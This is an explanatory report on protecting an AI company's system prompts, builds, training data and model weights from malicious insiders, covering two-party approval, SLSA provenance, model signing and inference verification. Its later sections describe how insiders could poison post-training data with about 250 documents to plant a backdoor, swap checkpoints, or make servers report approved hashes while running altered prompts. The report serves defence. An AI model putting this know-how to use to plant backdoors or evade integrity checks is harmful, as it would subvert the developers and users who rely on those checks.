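Two people who conspire can satisfy the rule. SLSA suggests only adding reviewers or using more senior ones, and warns that the returns diminish. Two-party approval still raises the minimum number of people needed for this route from one to two, and the company can limit which pairs are able to use it. Suppose 40 developers can all propose and approve changes, which makes 780 possible pairs. If prompt changes need the agreement of one of six named owners among them, only 219 of those pairs remain.

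Choosing the reviewer at random makes collusion even harder. If the server picks one of the six owners and accepts no one else's approval, an author outside the team who has one accomplice among the owners has a one-in-six chance of being assigned that accomplice. She could withdraw the request and try again, so the system should assign the same reviewer if she resubmits a similar change. An auditor can also look for pairs who approve each other's work unusually often, though most such pairs will just be members of the same small team.

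Even without colluding with the author, a junior reviewer may approve a change he dislikes because she decides on his promotion or says the launch depends on it. Asking for a more senior reviewer helps only if that reviewer is also senior to the author. It is better to choose reviewers from outside the author's reporting line and let them refer a disputed change to the security team without telling her. The author shouldn't be able to dismiss an objection or replace the reviewer with a more agreeable one. An executive who can direct both the author and the reviewer is a harder problem, which code host settings can't solve.

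Habitual approval is probably more common than either, although the studies above didn't measure it. The work encourages the habit. If a reviewer sees 20 changes a week and one in 10,000 is malicious, she can expect to meet one about every ten years, and until then approving everything would look like good judgement.

The company can check the host's records for signs that reviewers approve changes without reading them, such as an approval of forty files eight seconds after the request arrived. A minimum reading time would be easy to enforce, but reviewers would mostly learn to leave the page open. It's more useful to keep requests small, separate wording changes from reformatting, and have the reviewer write a sentence on what the edit will do. Planting suspicious test edits also helps, because reviewers then know they might see one this month.

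### How many approvers to require

Requiring two reviewers besides the author is most justified for the system prompt and the files that set its approval rules. It raises to three the number of people needed to make a change by that route. An insider who had also taken over one colleague's account could not complete the approval alone, and one tired or frightened reviewer would no longer be enough to let a change through. A single sentence in the system prompt can affect every conversation, and the extra review is modest work in a small repository.

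The arguments against requiring more than one reviewer are practical. Each reviewer may assume that the other has read the change properly, so the second approval adds delay but little protection. If each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of answering on the same day, 80% of changes can go ahead that day with one reviewer, 64% with two and 51% with three. To shorten the wait, managers tend to give approval rights to more people, which creates more possible accomplices and more accounts worth stealing. Staff who find the process too slow will also look for ways around it, such as using the emergency procedure or changing a live setting that needs no approval.

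One reviewer is a reasonable standard for most code, but if a file can change the model's behaviour, that reviewer should be a named owner. For the prompt and its approval rules, the company can add a second reviewer with a different task and a different manager. Before adding one, it should make sure that every other route to the live prompt requires at least one approval.

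## Checking what is built and deployed

Suppose two colleagues have agreed to cut the chatbot's answers from 200 words to 100, and the new prompt line is on the protected main branch. The chatbot still uses whatever prompt is on the servers, so a release engineer who can copy a different one there can bypass the rules on main. A 2022 episode of the Cloud Security Podcast by Google included the question of how a company that reviews every change and secures its build systems can know that the result is "actually what gets deployed to production".

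Companies close much of this gap by having the build service sign a record of where each package came from, and by refusing to run packages without a signed record. This works well for programs and for prompts shipped as files, but less well for settings that staff change while the service is running.

### From the approved commit to the server

For the prompt change, the chain works like this.

1. A build service starts a fresh environment, isolated from employees and from other builds, and fetches the approved commit directly from the official repository.
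2. It follows the build instructions in that commit and produces a package. For a prompt, this may only mean joining a few text files.
3. It calculates the package's hash and creates a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and which build process produced a file. The build steps themselves have no access to the signing key.
4. A release engineer or an automatic tool asks to deploy the package.
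5. A gate, which is a program that checks every such request, compares the package and its attestation with the company's policy and rejects the request if they don't fit.

Fetching from the repository keeps the engineer's laptop out of the process. Here are the main fields of an attestation in SLSA's format, with invented values.

| Field | Value for the prompt change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| subject | system-prompt package, hash 5d07… | The file that the attestation describes |
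| buildType | "Prompt package, version 1" | The template for the build, which determines how to read the other fields |
| externalParameters | Repository chatbot-prompts, branch main | Everything that whoever started the build could choose |
| resolvedDependencies | Commit 9e3c… | The exact version that the service fetched |
| builder.id | The company's release build service | The platform that ran the build and recorded these details |
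| metadata | Build 4172, with start and end times | A reference for finding the logs |

The hash in the subject field exposes later changes to the package, and the signature exposes changes to the attestation. Both protections work only if the gate checks them. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* says that provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". The gate should check the signature and the hash, confirm that this key may sign for this build service, and compare the repository, build type and parameters with the expected values. It should also reject any unrecognised parameter.

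A valid attestation identifies the commit but doesn't show that anyone approved it. The gate must therefore accept only commits that reached main under the two-party rule, or also require the code host's signed summary. An old prompt's attestation also remains valid, so the gate needs the position check described earlier, which rejects commits that don't descend from the last one deployed.

Anyone who can edit the gate's list of expected values without a second person's approval can add their own repository to it. SLSA suggests two-party control over that list. A company with thousands of servers may prefer to check each package once and have the checker sign the result. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines a format for the signed result. Each server then has to confirm that the right checker signed the summary and that it covers the package the server requested, since a genuine summary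 for another package would also have a valid signature.

### The SLSA build levels

SLSA grades builds separately from the source levels in the previous section. SLSA's *Build* sets out the current levels.

| Level | Main requirement | Effect on an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the repository, but is trivial to forge |
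| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | Exposes changes made to the package after the build; evading the check takes a deliberate attack, which may still be easy |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from the build steps | Stops an engineer who can start builds from altering other builds or forging their provenance, unless she finds a serious flaw in the platform |

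SLSA says level 2 deters people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. This argument is reasonable when the insider wants to stay employed, but weaker when the insider has already decided to leave.

Even level 3 does not cover a malicious insider at the build platform, according to SLSA's verification advice, which is written for an adversary who can start builds and upload packages but has no insider access to trusted systems. If an AI company runs its own build service, that insider would be a colleague of the engineer. If it rents one, the insider would work for the supplier. The supplier's staff probably care less about what the chatbot tells people, but the company can't supervise them.

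The working draft of SLSA's next version begins to address the risk from platform administrators. A proposed track for build environments would require the platform to prove before each build that the environment had started from the expected image, with remote access switched off. At the highest level, the build would run in a trusted execution environment, which uses the processor to shield a running machine from the people who control its host. Another draft level would require a complete list of what the build fetched. That list is currently made on a best-effort basis, so an attestation can omit a file that a build script downloads partway through.

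### Changes to the build instructions

The service's instructions for building the prompt might be to join three text files, check the total length and package the result. An employee who could change these instructions could leave out the file of safety rules without editing the approved text. The attestation shows signs of most such changes, but not all.

| Power that someone holds | Sign it leaves | Fix |
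|---|---|---|
| Start a build from another branch or a private copy | An unexpected repository, or a commit that isn't on main | The gate accepts only the official repository and commits on main |
| Supply build steps by hand | The steps have a different source from the usual one | The gate requires the steps stored in the repository |
| Set an option when starting a build | An unfamiliar external parameter | The gate rejects it, and the company moves options into reviewed files |
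| Edit the build file in the repository | A normal attestation; only the commit history shows the edit | The build file gets the same owners and approval rule as the prompt |
| Log in to a build while it runs | At level 3, the access should appear among the external parameters | Switch off such logins for release builds |
| Write to the store of finished pieces that builds reuse | Possibly none, since the attestation still lists the right source | Let only the platform write to it, or require provenance for every piece |
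| Administer the build platform | Possibly none | Two-person changes to the platform, and a second build elsewhere |

Edits to the build file deserve the most attention because they pass through the official process. A reviewer may approve a line that changes the order in which files are joined without much scrutiny. The build service can help by automatically generating the assembled prompt with and without the edit.

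SLSA recommends keeping build options in files beside the source instead of passing them in when a build starts. Checking the commit then also checks the options. The drawback is that engineers must make a commit before trying a different option, so it is sensible to let them experiment freely on a test service whose packages the production gate never accepts.

### SolarWinds and xz

In two well-known attacks, the released software differed from the source that reviewers could read. Intruders at SolarWinds planted a program on the build platform to target Orion, which companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. According to *SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, one of the firms that investigated, the program watched for Orion builds and checked hashes so that a failed build wouldn't alert the developers. It then swapped one source file for a version with a back door and restored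 the original when the build ended. Krebs on Security (2021) reports a trial in October 2019, when SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing the intruders' test code. By February 2020 the intruders were inserting the back door itself, and SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it as a normal update. The attack became public that December.

The company's signature was genuine, and a provenance attestation might not have helped either. The swap happened after the build server had its source, so an attestation could still have correctly named the approved commit. SLSA claims only that its higher levels would have made it harder for the intruders to forge provenance and to stay on the platform. The intruders' program restarted with the server, so building each release in a new environment would have removed it, unless they also controlled the image used to create those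 environments.

The xz case is closer to insider modification, because the person responsible had legitimate access. xz is a compression program that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about three years earning its maintainer's trust, then released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a back door into computers that accept remote logins through the program ssh. Freund (2024) reported the back door on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, after noticing that logins used too much processor time. In his test, a refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

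Most of the harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that activated it was only in the release archives, which the maintainers prepare separately and many Linux distributions build from. In a follow-up message, Freund (2024) wrote that a build from the repository would not have included the back door.

| Check | SolarWinds | xz |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the repository | No; the altered file wasn't there | Unlikely; the trigger was missing and the rest looked like test data |
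| Signature on the release | No; the company signed the altered version | No; Jia Tan signed the archives |
| Provenance and a gate | Probably not; the listed source could have been correct | Yes, if the gate required an archive built from the repository by an approved service |
| A new environment for each build | Probably, unless the intruders controlled its image | No; the archive carried the trigger into any environment |
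| A separate rebuild from the repository | Yes, if the intruders hadn't reached the second system | Yes, but only under conditions that activate the back door |

The "yes" for provenance in the xz case applies only to the attack as it happened. If Jia Tan had put the trigger in the repository too, an uncompromised build service would have included it and signed an accurate attestation. Only reviewers could then have stopped the attack, by noticing a few odd lines in a build script.

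### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if repeating it under the same conditions gives a bit-for-bit identical file. Anyone with the source can then rebuild the file and compare hashes without trusting the original build service. Many builds fail this test for reasons unrelated to tampering, such as recording the build time in the file.

In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025), a NixOS developer, tried the method on xz. NixOS is a Linux distribution that had shipped the harmful version, although the back door never became active there. Malka built xz once from the release archive and once from the repository, then compared the results. Comparing the archive directly with the repository would not have worked, because legitimate archives often contain extra generated files.

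At first, the library built from the archive was identical to the one built from the repository. The script in the archive installed the back door only if it found signs of a Debian or Red Hat package build, and NixOS had neither. After Malka set one of the variables the script checked for, the library built from the archive was 258 KB, while the one from the repository was 210 KB. The experiment supports rebuilding as a check, but Malka already knew which variable to set. A company should rebuild its software under the same conditions as the version it deploys, or it will miss changes that appear only under those conditions.

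Malka also rebuilt the basic NixOS tools from 17 snapshots taken between 2017 and 2023. The tool xz was reproducible in every snapshot. In 12 of them, one or two other tools were not reproducible, but they were usually the same tools, so the distribution could exclude them and still check the rest.

An AI company can use reproducible builds to guard against its own build administrators. It runs two build services under different administrators and deploys a package only if both produce the same hash, so altering a build takes two administrators instead of one. SolarWinds adopted a similar design after the attack. In June 2022 it described short-lived build environments, identical outputs each time, and builds run in parallel to reveal unexpected changes. Building everything twice takes roughly double the computing, engineers have to spend time removing harmless differences between the builds,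 and no release can go out until the slower build finishes.

The two services can still produce the same bad result if both use the same corrupted compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that could pass its back door on to later versions of itself. Malka considers such an attack extremely complex and assumes that none occurred in the xz case.

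A system prompt is easy to build reproducibly because the package is only a few pages of text. A laptop can rebuild it in a second, and anyone who doubts the hash can read the result.

### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has run a gate of this kind for years on Borg, the system that distributes its programs across its machines. Google (2019) presented the gate as a defence against insiders that covers configuration as well as code. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes it in more detail.

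At Google, each service runs under an identity, and each identity has a policy. The default policy requires the code to come from a set place in Google's repository, which generally means a second engineer has reviewed it. It also requires that Google can trace the package back to readable source, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. Settings supplied at deployment go through the same review, so nobody can change a command-line option on their own. Edits to the policy are also code changes that need review.

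In enforcing mode, Borg's central controller checks each submitted job against the policy before issuing the certificate that the job needs to identify itself to other services. A job that fails doesn't start, even if the person submitting it has permission to run that service. In continuous validation mode, Google checks jobs at least once a day after they start and notifies the service's owners of any that break the current policy. In rare cases a service can opt out of enforcement with an adequate reason, and continuous validation then serves as an audit-only mode. There is a separate override for emergencies.

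Lees and Chuvakin (2025) recall in *How Google Does It* that Google's first policies ran in a dry-run mode, which recorded violations without blocking anything. This revealed old problems, but the operations staff spent their time fixing them instead of preventing new ones. For new projects, Google now usually monitors only long enough to confirm that the rules are right, then enforces them. An AI company adding deployment checks to an existing chatbot would probably need a longer trial, because a wrong rule could block an urgent repair.

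Google's policies are strictest for services that can read user data. An AI developer also needs strict policies for services that can change a model's behaviour, such as the one that stores system prompts. That service may hold no personal data, but one edit there can change what millions of people are told. Google makes an exception for the iterative development of machine-learning code, where it says review before deployment fits poorly and other controls compensate. It doesn't say what those controls are or how many unauthorised jobs its deployment check has blocked, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls or the check work.

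### Prompts and settings changed at run time

A gate checks a package when it starts, but doesn't cover the settings database that some services read while running. When staff edit the prompt there, usually through a web dashboard, no attestation records the edit. Such an edit is one possible explanation for the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt.

Settings that look minor can undo an approved prompt. A feature flag, which turns a function on or off without a new release, might control whether the server includes the paragraph on medical advice. If a filter scores each answer's risk from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8, raising the threshold to 0.99 would let nearly everything through. A routing rule could send the public's questions to an experimental version that colleagues had approved only for internal tests. Nobody would have authorised that combination, even though each prompt and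 model in it had a valid approval.

A company has four main ways to control such settings, and most will need more than one.

| Option | What it achieves | Cost in speed | Who can still get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the setting in the repository | Every change goes through review, the build and the gate | Perhaps an hour for a change that used to take a minute | Operators who can edit the running server |
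| Sign each approved version, and have servers refuse unsigned ones | A direct edit to the database has no effect | Little, once the approval is complete | Whoever controls the signing key or the program that checks it |
| Require two-party approval in the dashboard | One person with dashboard access can't make a change alone | The wait for a colleague | Administrators of the dashboard or its database |
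| Compare the live state with the approved state | Reveals unauthorised changes by any route | None for ordinary changes | Anyone who controls what the server reports |

The repository is the best place for the system prompt, which seldom needs to change within minutes. For settings that do, signing and dashboard approval work well together. The dashboard collects a second person's approval, and a separate service confirms it and signs the new value. The servers accept only signed values, so an administrator can't change a setting by editing the database directly. This adds very little protection if the same administrator also runs the signing service, because he could sign the change himself.

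Some changes have to be quick. If a new feature starts giving dangerous answers at night, the engineer on call should be able to switch it off without waking anyone. The company can approve some changes in advance. For example, it can let one person turn a feature off or lower the filter's threshold so that it blocks more, but require two people to turn the feature on or raise the threshold. SLSA similarly lets a gate accept a range of values for a build parameter if every value in the range is known to be safe. Whoever sets the range has to consider abuse in both directions, because an insider could also lower the threshold until the chatbot refused to discuss a particular election.

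### Comparing live with approved state

To check that its servers are running what was approved, the company keeps a signed list of approved values, including the hash of the prompt, the filter thresholds, the routing rules and the model version. A separate program regularly reads the current values from every server and reports any difference. The staff who can change the servers shouldn't be able to edit the list or stop the program from reporting.

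Periodic checks can miss short-lived edits. If checks come every T minutes and an edit made at a random moment lasts d minutes, with d shorter than T, the probability of catching it is d/T. An hourly check has a 17% chance of catching a ten-minute edit, and a daily check has a 0.7% chance. Checking every minute would catch it, as would having the server record the prompt's hash with each answer. Those records would also let investigators identify which users received the altered answers.

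The comparison has to allow for legitimate differences, or staff will learn to ignore its alarms. During a gradual release, some servers correctly use the old prompt while others use the new one, and an experiment may involve five approved versions at once. If the server inserts today's date into the prompt, the company should compare the template before the date is added. The company must also decide who acts on a mismatch. Restoring the approved version automatically is fastest, but it could undo an urgent repair that nobody has added to the approved list.

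An operator with full control of a server is the hardest case, because he can make it report the approved hash while it uses another prompt. Companies reduce this power by removing routine logins to production machines and replacing the running software often. Google, for example, treats its containers, the sealed packages in which its programs run, as unchangeable and frequently redeploys them from a complete rebuild, so an edit made by hand lasts only until the next deployment. The company can also send test questions through the public service and compare the answers with those of a clean copy, although a small sample would probably miss a narrow edit. The same problem arises when verifying which model weights a server has loaded.

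## Protecting model weights and training data

An operator who can make a server report the wrong hash for a prompt can do the same for model weights, but the company can't check weights by reading them. A reviewer can see at once that a 200 in a prompt has become 100. Reading a model's 13 billion weights at one per second, without a break, would take her about 412 years, and she would learn nothing from the individual numbers. Comparing two versions doesn't help either, because ordinary training changes most of the weights.

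Developers therefore control the parts of training and deployment that people and programs can check. They review the data and code that go into training, record the process that produced each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one point in training), and confirm that servers load that exact file. They need to check both the training process and the file because someone could tamper with the data before training or swap the file afterward.

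### Sabotage, subversion and the insider's route

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model less capable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. If ByteDance's disputed account is true, its intern committed sabotage.

A subverted model might have a political slant that shows in many of its answers, or a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The most extreme form is what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty, in which the model would work for the attacker in all sorts of situations without needing a trigger. They think current models aren't capable of this but may be soon.

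Ordinary testing should catch sabotage, which lowers benchmark scores, and broad slants, which repeated questions reveal, but it can miss a dormant backdoor.

Much of the text used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, comes from the public web, so an outsider can try to plant bad data there but can't control whether the company's filters remove it. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, mostly uses private data, so Banerjee and Aarne regard it as the insider's route. An employee may know how the filters work and which examples the company will use. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this data less strictly, but they give no measurements. The people with the necessary access include junior researchers who handle data and weights every day and executives who can override controls.

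Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, in which someone trains an altered model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one, than about crude edits to the weights. Crude edits are easier to notice because setting weights to zero leaves obvious zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's error rate jump above the figures logged for earlier checkpoints. Careful further training may leave neither sign.

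### How few documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, designed to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

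The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, which is closer to how an insider would alter a model. Souly and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests.

The figure of 250 documents may not hold for more complex behaviours or larger models, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Banerjee and Aarne cite the study as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, but it found larger and smaller models about equally vulnerable to a given number of documents. They also cite a separate comparison of 24 models, which found that larger ones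 learned harmful behaviour faster.

Because an attack needs so few poisoned documents, the order of an AI company's checks matters. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an outsider has to plant about 250,000 to get 250 through, while an employee who can add files after the filter has run needs only 250. The company can prevent this by filtering last, recording the dataset's hash immediately afterwards, and having the training job reject any dataset with a different hash. Researchers have also produced poisoned data that filters miss even when defenders know what to look for.

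### Signing a checkpoint

Developers can sign a checkpoint's weights with the same cryptography used to sign commits and packages. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a standard format for this. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, explains the steps.

1. When training ends, a signing program calculates a hash for each of the model's files. These include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments (tokens) that the model processes. For very large files, the program can hash portions separately to save time.
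2. It puts the hashes into a list with a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same list. A single root hash can then stand for the whole model.
3. It signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. Just before a server loads the model, a verifier checks the signature and confirms that company policy accepts this signer. It then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

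Signing one list is safer than signing every file separately, because somebody could otherwise combine genuine weights with a genuine but outdated configuration.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and release. A second signature at release can show that the model went through the official publishing process.

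The program needs a signing key that employees can't use. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends giving the training job a short-lived certificate, like the one an engineer gets with gitsign, and recording the signature in a public log. The certificate can be tied to the identity of the job or of a developer. The job's identity protects better against insiders, because a developer who can sign in her own name could sign a model she had altered. Sigstore says the log is meant to prevent a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The log alone only makes such a signature visible, so somebody has to monitor it and act.

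NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the signing software shortly afterwards, on 4 April. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated the signing format. These signatures protect people who download a model, but a company worried about its own staff also has to sign the checkpoints that never leave its systems.

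### A swapped model and a poisoned one

If an engineer with write access to the weight storage replaces the approved checkpoint with one she has altered, the server recalculates the hashes, finds a mismatch and refuses to load the model. If she signs the altered checkpoint with her own key, the server rejects it because she is not an approved signer under the policy. An old checkpoint with a valid signature would pass both checks, so the policy must also specify the root hash currently approved for release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise each deployment, and that somebody independently confirm that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint.

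The verifier should also reject any file missing from the signed list. Files in some model formats, such as pickle, can run code when a server opens them. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a loading policy.

Several well-placed people could still get round the signature.

| Power that someone holds | Sign it leaves | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Change the code of the job that signs checkpoints | A valid signature, but an unfamiliar commit in the training record | The signing service accepts only jobs started from approved code |
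| Edit the policy on signers and approved hashes | An entry in the policy's history | Two-party approval for edits to the policy |
| Administer the servers that load the model | Possibly none on those servers | Hash checks and tests of the answers, run by another team |
| Add examples to the training data | None in the signature | Approve the dataset and fix its hash before training |

The case in the last row is the most serious. If somebody adds 250 poisoned documents to the training data, the training job trains on them, hashes the resulting weights and signs the list of hashes. Every later check succeeds because the servers are loading the file that the job produced. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data.

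The first version of OMS doesn't record where the training data came from. Maruseac and colleagues list this among the details the format should add later. Until then, the company needs another signed record, much like a build attestation, that connects each checkpoint to its origins. CoSAI describes a progression in three stages. A company first protects individual models, then uses chains of signatures to link each model to those it came from, and finally keeps detailed records that software can check against company policy.

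Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) list the information a developer can tie to a training run and the hash of its output. The record for a model trained to give shorter answers might look like the one below, which adds the parent checkpoint to their list and uses invented values.

| Item | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Root hash 71be… | Identifies the exact weights |
| Parent checkpoint | Root hash c04a… | Shows which version the training started from |
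| Data | "short-answers", version 12, hash 88f1… | Shows whether colleagues approved this version |
| Training code | Commit 3ad9… | Leads to the author and the reviewer |
| Software environment | Hash of the package in which the job ran | Exposes an altered library |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, hash of the random seeds | Helps an auditor repeat the run |
| Logs | Start and end times, hash of the log file | Exposes later edits to the log |

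The release gate can compare the hash of a checkpoint's training data with the list of approved datasets and reject a checkpoint trained on anything else. If the company discovers months later that version 12 of a dataset was poisoned, it can use the training record to find every model trained on that version and every model descended from those. Without the record, it would have to suspect all its recent models. The record won't reveal poisoning that reviewers missed when they approved the dataset.

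Tampering during a training run is harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training changes the weights at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A complete record of the run would include the weights, data and internal state at each step. For a model with 13 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 26 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone for 100,000 steps would take 2.6 million gigabytes.

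A practical compromise is to sign a checkpoint every few hours and link each one to the previous one. An auditor could then repeat the training between two checkpoints and compare the results. Even without tampering, the results seldom match exactly, because computers round numbers and the total depends slightly on the order of addition. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training runs that others can reproduce exactly. For now, a repeat could expose a large intervention, but a small one might be mistaken for a rounding difference.

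### Approving data, reward code and settings

The inputs to training are much easier to review than the weights. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model answers many questions, a program called the reward code scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To shorten the answers, an engineer might have the program deduct points for every word beyond 100. If she also added a line that gave a small bonus for praising the company's owner, a colleague could spot it by reading the code. After training, the line's effect would be spread across billions of weights and much harder to find. Reward code should therefore have the same protection as the system prompt, with a named owner and two-party approval.

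A small edit to the training configuration can matter as much as a larger edit to the training data. The configuration sets which datasets the job uses and how often the model trains on each one. Changing a 1 to a 10 could make the model train on a small dataset ten times as often, so the page where reviewers approve the change should show how much the model would train on each dataset with and without it.

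Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to authorise changes to the datasets and storing the data on systems where no one can overwrite it. The company should recalculate the hashes periodically and log every filter and conversion it applies. It should record the address and collection time of web text. It should also record which model wrote any machine-generated text, because a compromised model could pass hidden traits to its successor. Examples from outside contractors need closer scrutiny, since the company can't see how the contractors produced them.

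Reading a random sample can reveal poisoned data in a small dataset but is very unlikely to in a very large one. If 250 of the 50,000 examples in a post-training dataset are poisoned, a sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰), although the reader still has to recognise it. If 250 documents are poisoned in a pre-training collection of 260 million, the chance falls to about 0.06%. For post-training data, reviewers can do better by reading everything that has changed since the last approved version, grouped by who added it.

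Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to check a representative sample of Claude's post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how the model should behave. Anthropic didn't design the check to catch insiders. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing. This suggests the data was free of widespread problems, but it is weak evidence against a hidden backdoor, because a sample can easily miss a few hundred examples and poisoned ones may look harmless.

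The filters need protection too, since an employee who weakened one could let poisoned data through without touching the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that several people authorise changes to a filter and that the company occasionally plant known bad samples to see whether the filter still removes them. They admit that many of their recommendations would slow researchers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers change data freely for small experiments and require approval only for runs whose weights might reach users. The release gate then has to reject any checkpoint descended from an experimental run.

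### Two-party control of weights at Anthropic

By May 2025 Anthropic had introduced two-party control for its model weights, a measure it had recommended in 2023. An employee who needs access must give a reason, get a colleague's authorisation and log in with a physical security key, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The access expires automatically.

According to the report, Anthropic also controls code changes in repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. It requires signed commits, extra reviews for some changes, and designated teams to own the critical parts. At the time of the report, it was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways of bypassing them.

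Anthropic designed these measures chiefly against theft. Its ASL-3 safety standard requires the company to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights. The standard covers "basic" insiders, defined as employees with no access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. Most people who could swap a checkpoint are in the second group. They still have to follow the two-party procedure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the standard would stop them.

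The procedure could also help against tampering. If it covers writing to the weight storage as well as reading from it, an employee can't replace a checkpoint without a colleague's authorisation. But the colleague may not see what the employee does with the access. A company can reduce this weakness by granting read and write access separately. An engineer investigating a fault may need to read the weights, but normally only the training job needs to write them. Restricting access to the weights doesn't limit what someone can add to the training data.

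Anthropic has since widened its stated aims. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) defines security as preventing the "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. The roadmap sets a July 2027 target for strengthening internal systems against attempts to compromise weights and training, and includes a plan for central records of AI development.

### Checking that answers come from the approved weights

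Signing protects a stored file, but Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, that it doesn't cover the answers a model produces. A server could verify the right file and then use another, or run the right weights incorrectly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went undetected for weeks, and the hash of the weights would have been correct throughout.

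Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and inference verification checks that an answer came from running a particular set of weights correctly. The obvious method is to repeat the calculation on a trusted machine, but the rounding differences that hamper repeated training also affect answers. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model received the same input 1,000 times with randomness switched off and gave 80 different answers.

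Their method allows for this. To choose each token, the server takes the model's score for every possible token and adds some random noise:

total score = model's score + temperature × noise

The temperature setting controls how varied the answers are. The server picks the token with the highest total, which includes noise generated from a starting number called a seed. A verifier that knows the seed can recreate the noise. The verifier runs the finished text through its own trusted copy of the model and works out which token it would have picked at each position. It then measures the gap between that token's total and the total of the token the server picked. The gap is zero if the two tokens are the same.

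Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.10 for "short" and 5.09 for "brief", and the server output "brief". Rounding could explain this gap. If the server had output a word with a total of 2.3, that would be evidence that it used different weights or settings. The verifier adds up the evidence over many tokens before raising an alarm.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the server was running correctly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a version with much less precise weights from the correct one. Smaller deviations took thousands of tokens to detect, and a slight change in temperature was hard to detect for one model when the honest machines used different hardware. The experiments tested imprecise weights, wrong settings and simulated bugs in models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They are only indirect evidence of how well the method would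 catch a backdoored model.

A mathematical proof of each calculation would give the strongest assurance, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters. A verifier can also compare summaries of the model's internal calculations, which reveals imprecise weights within a few tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that these summaries show only that a text is consistent with the model. Somebody could produce the text another way and calculate matching summaries afterwards.

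Unlike testing a model with prepared questions, checking real answers doesn't require the company to guess the trigger. Suppose a swapped model alters one answer in 10,000 and the service gives ten million answers a day. If the verifier replays a random 1% of them, it will examine about ten altered answers daily. Each should stand out if the approved model would have answered very differently. A trigger that somebody uses only once would probably go undetected.

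Anthropic aimed to build a prototype of what it called "provable inference" by the end of September 2026. It said that sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had a prototype working on its live service that checks whether answers come from one particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had caught "one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could give the assurance it wants.

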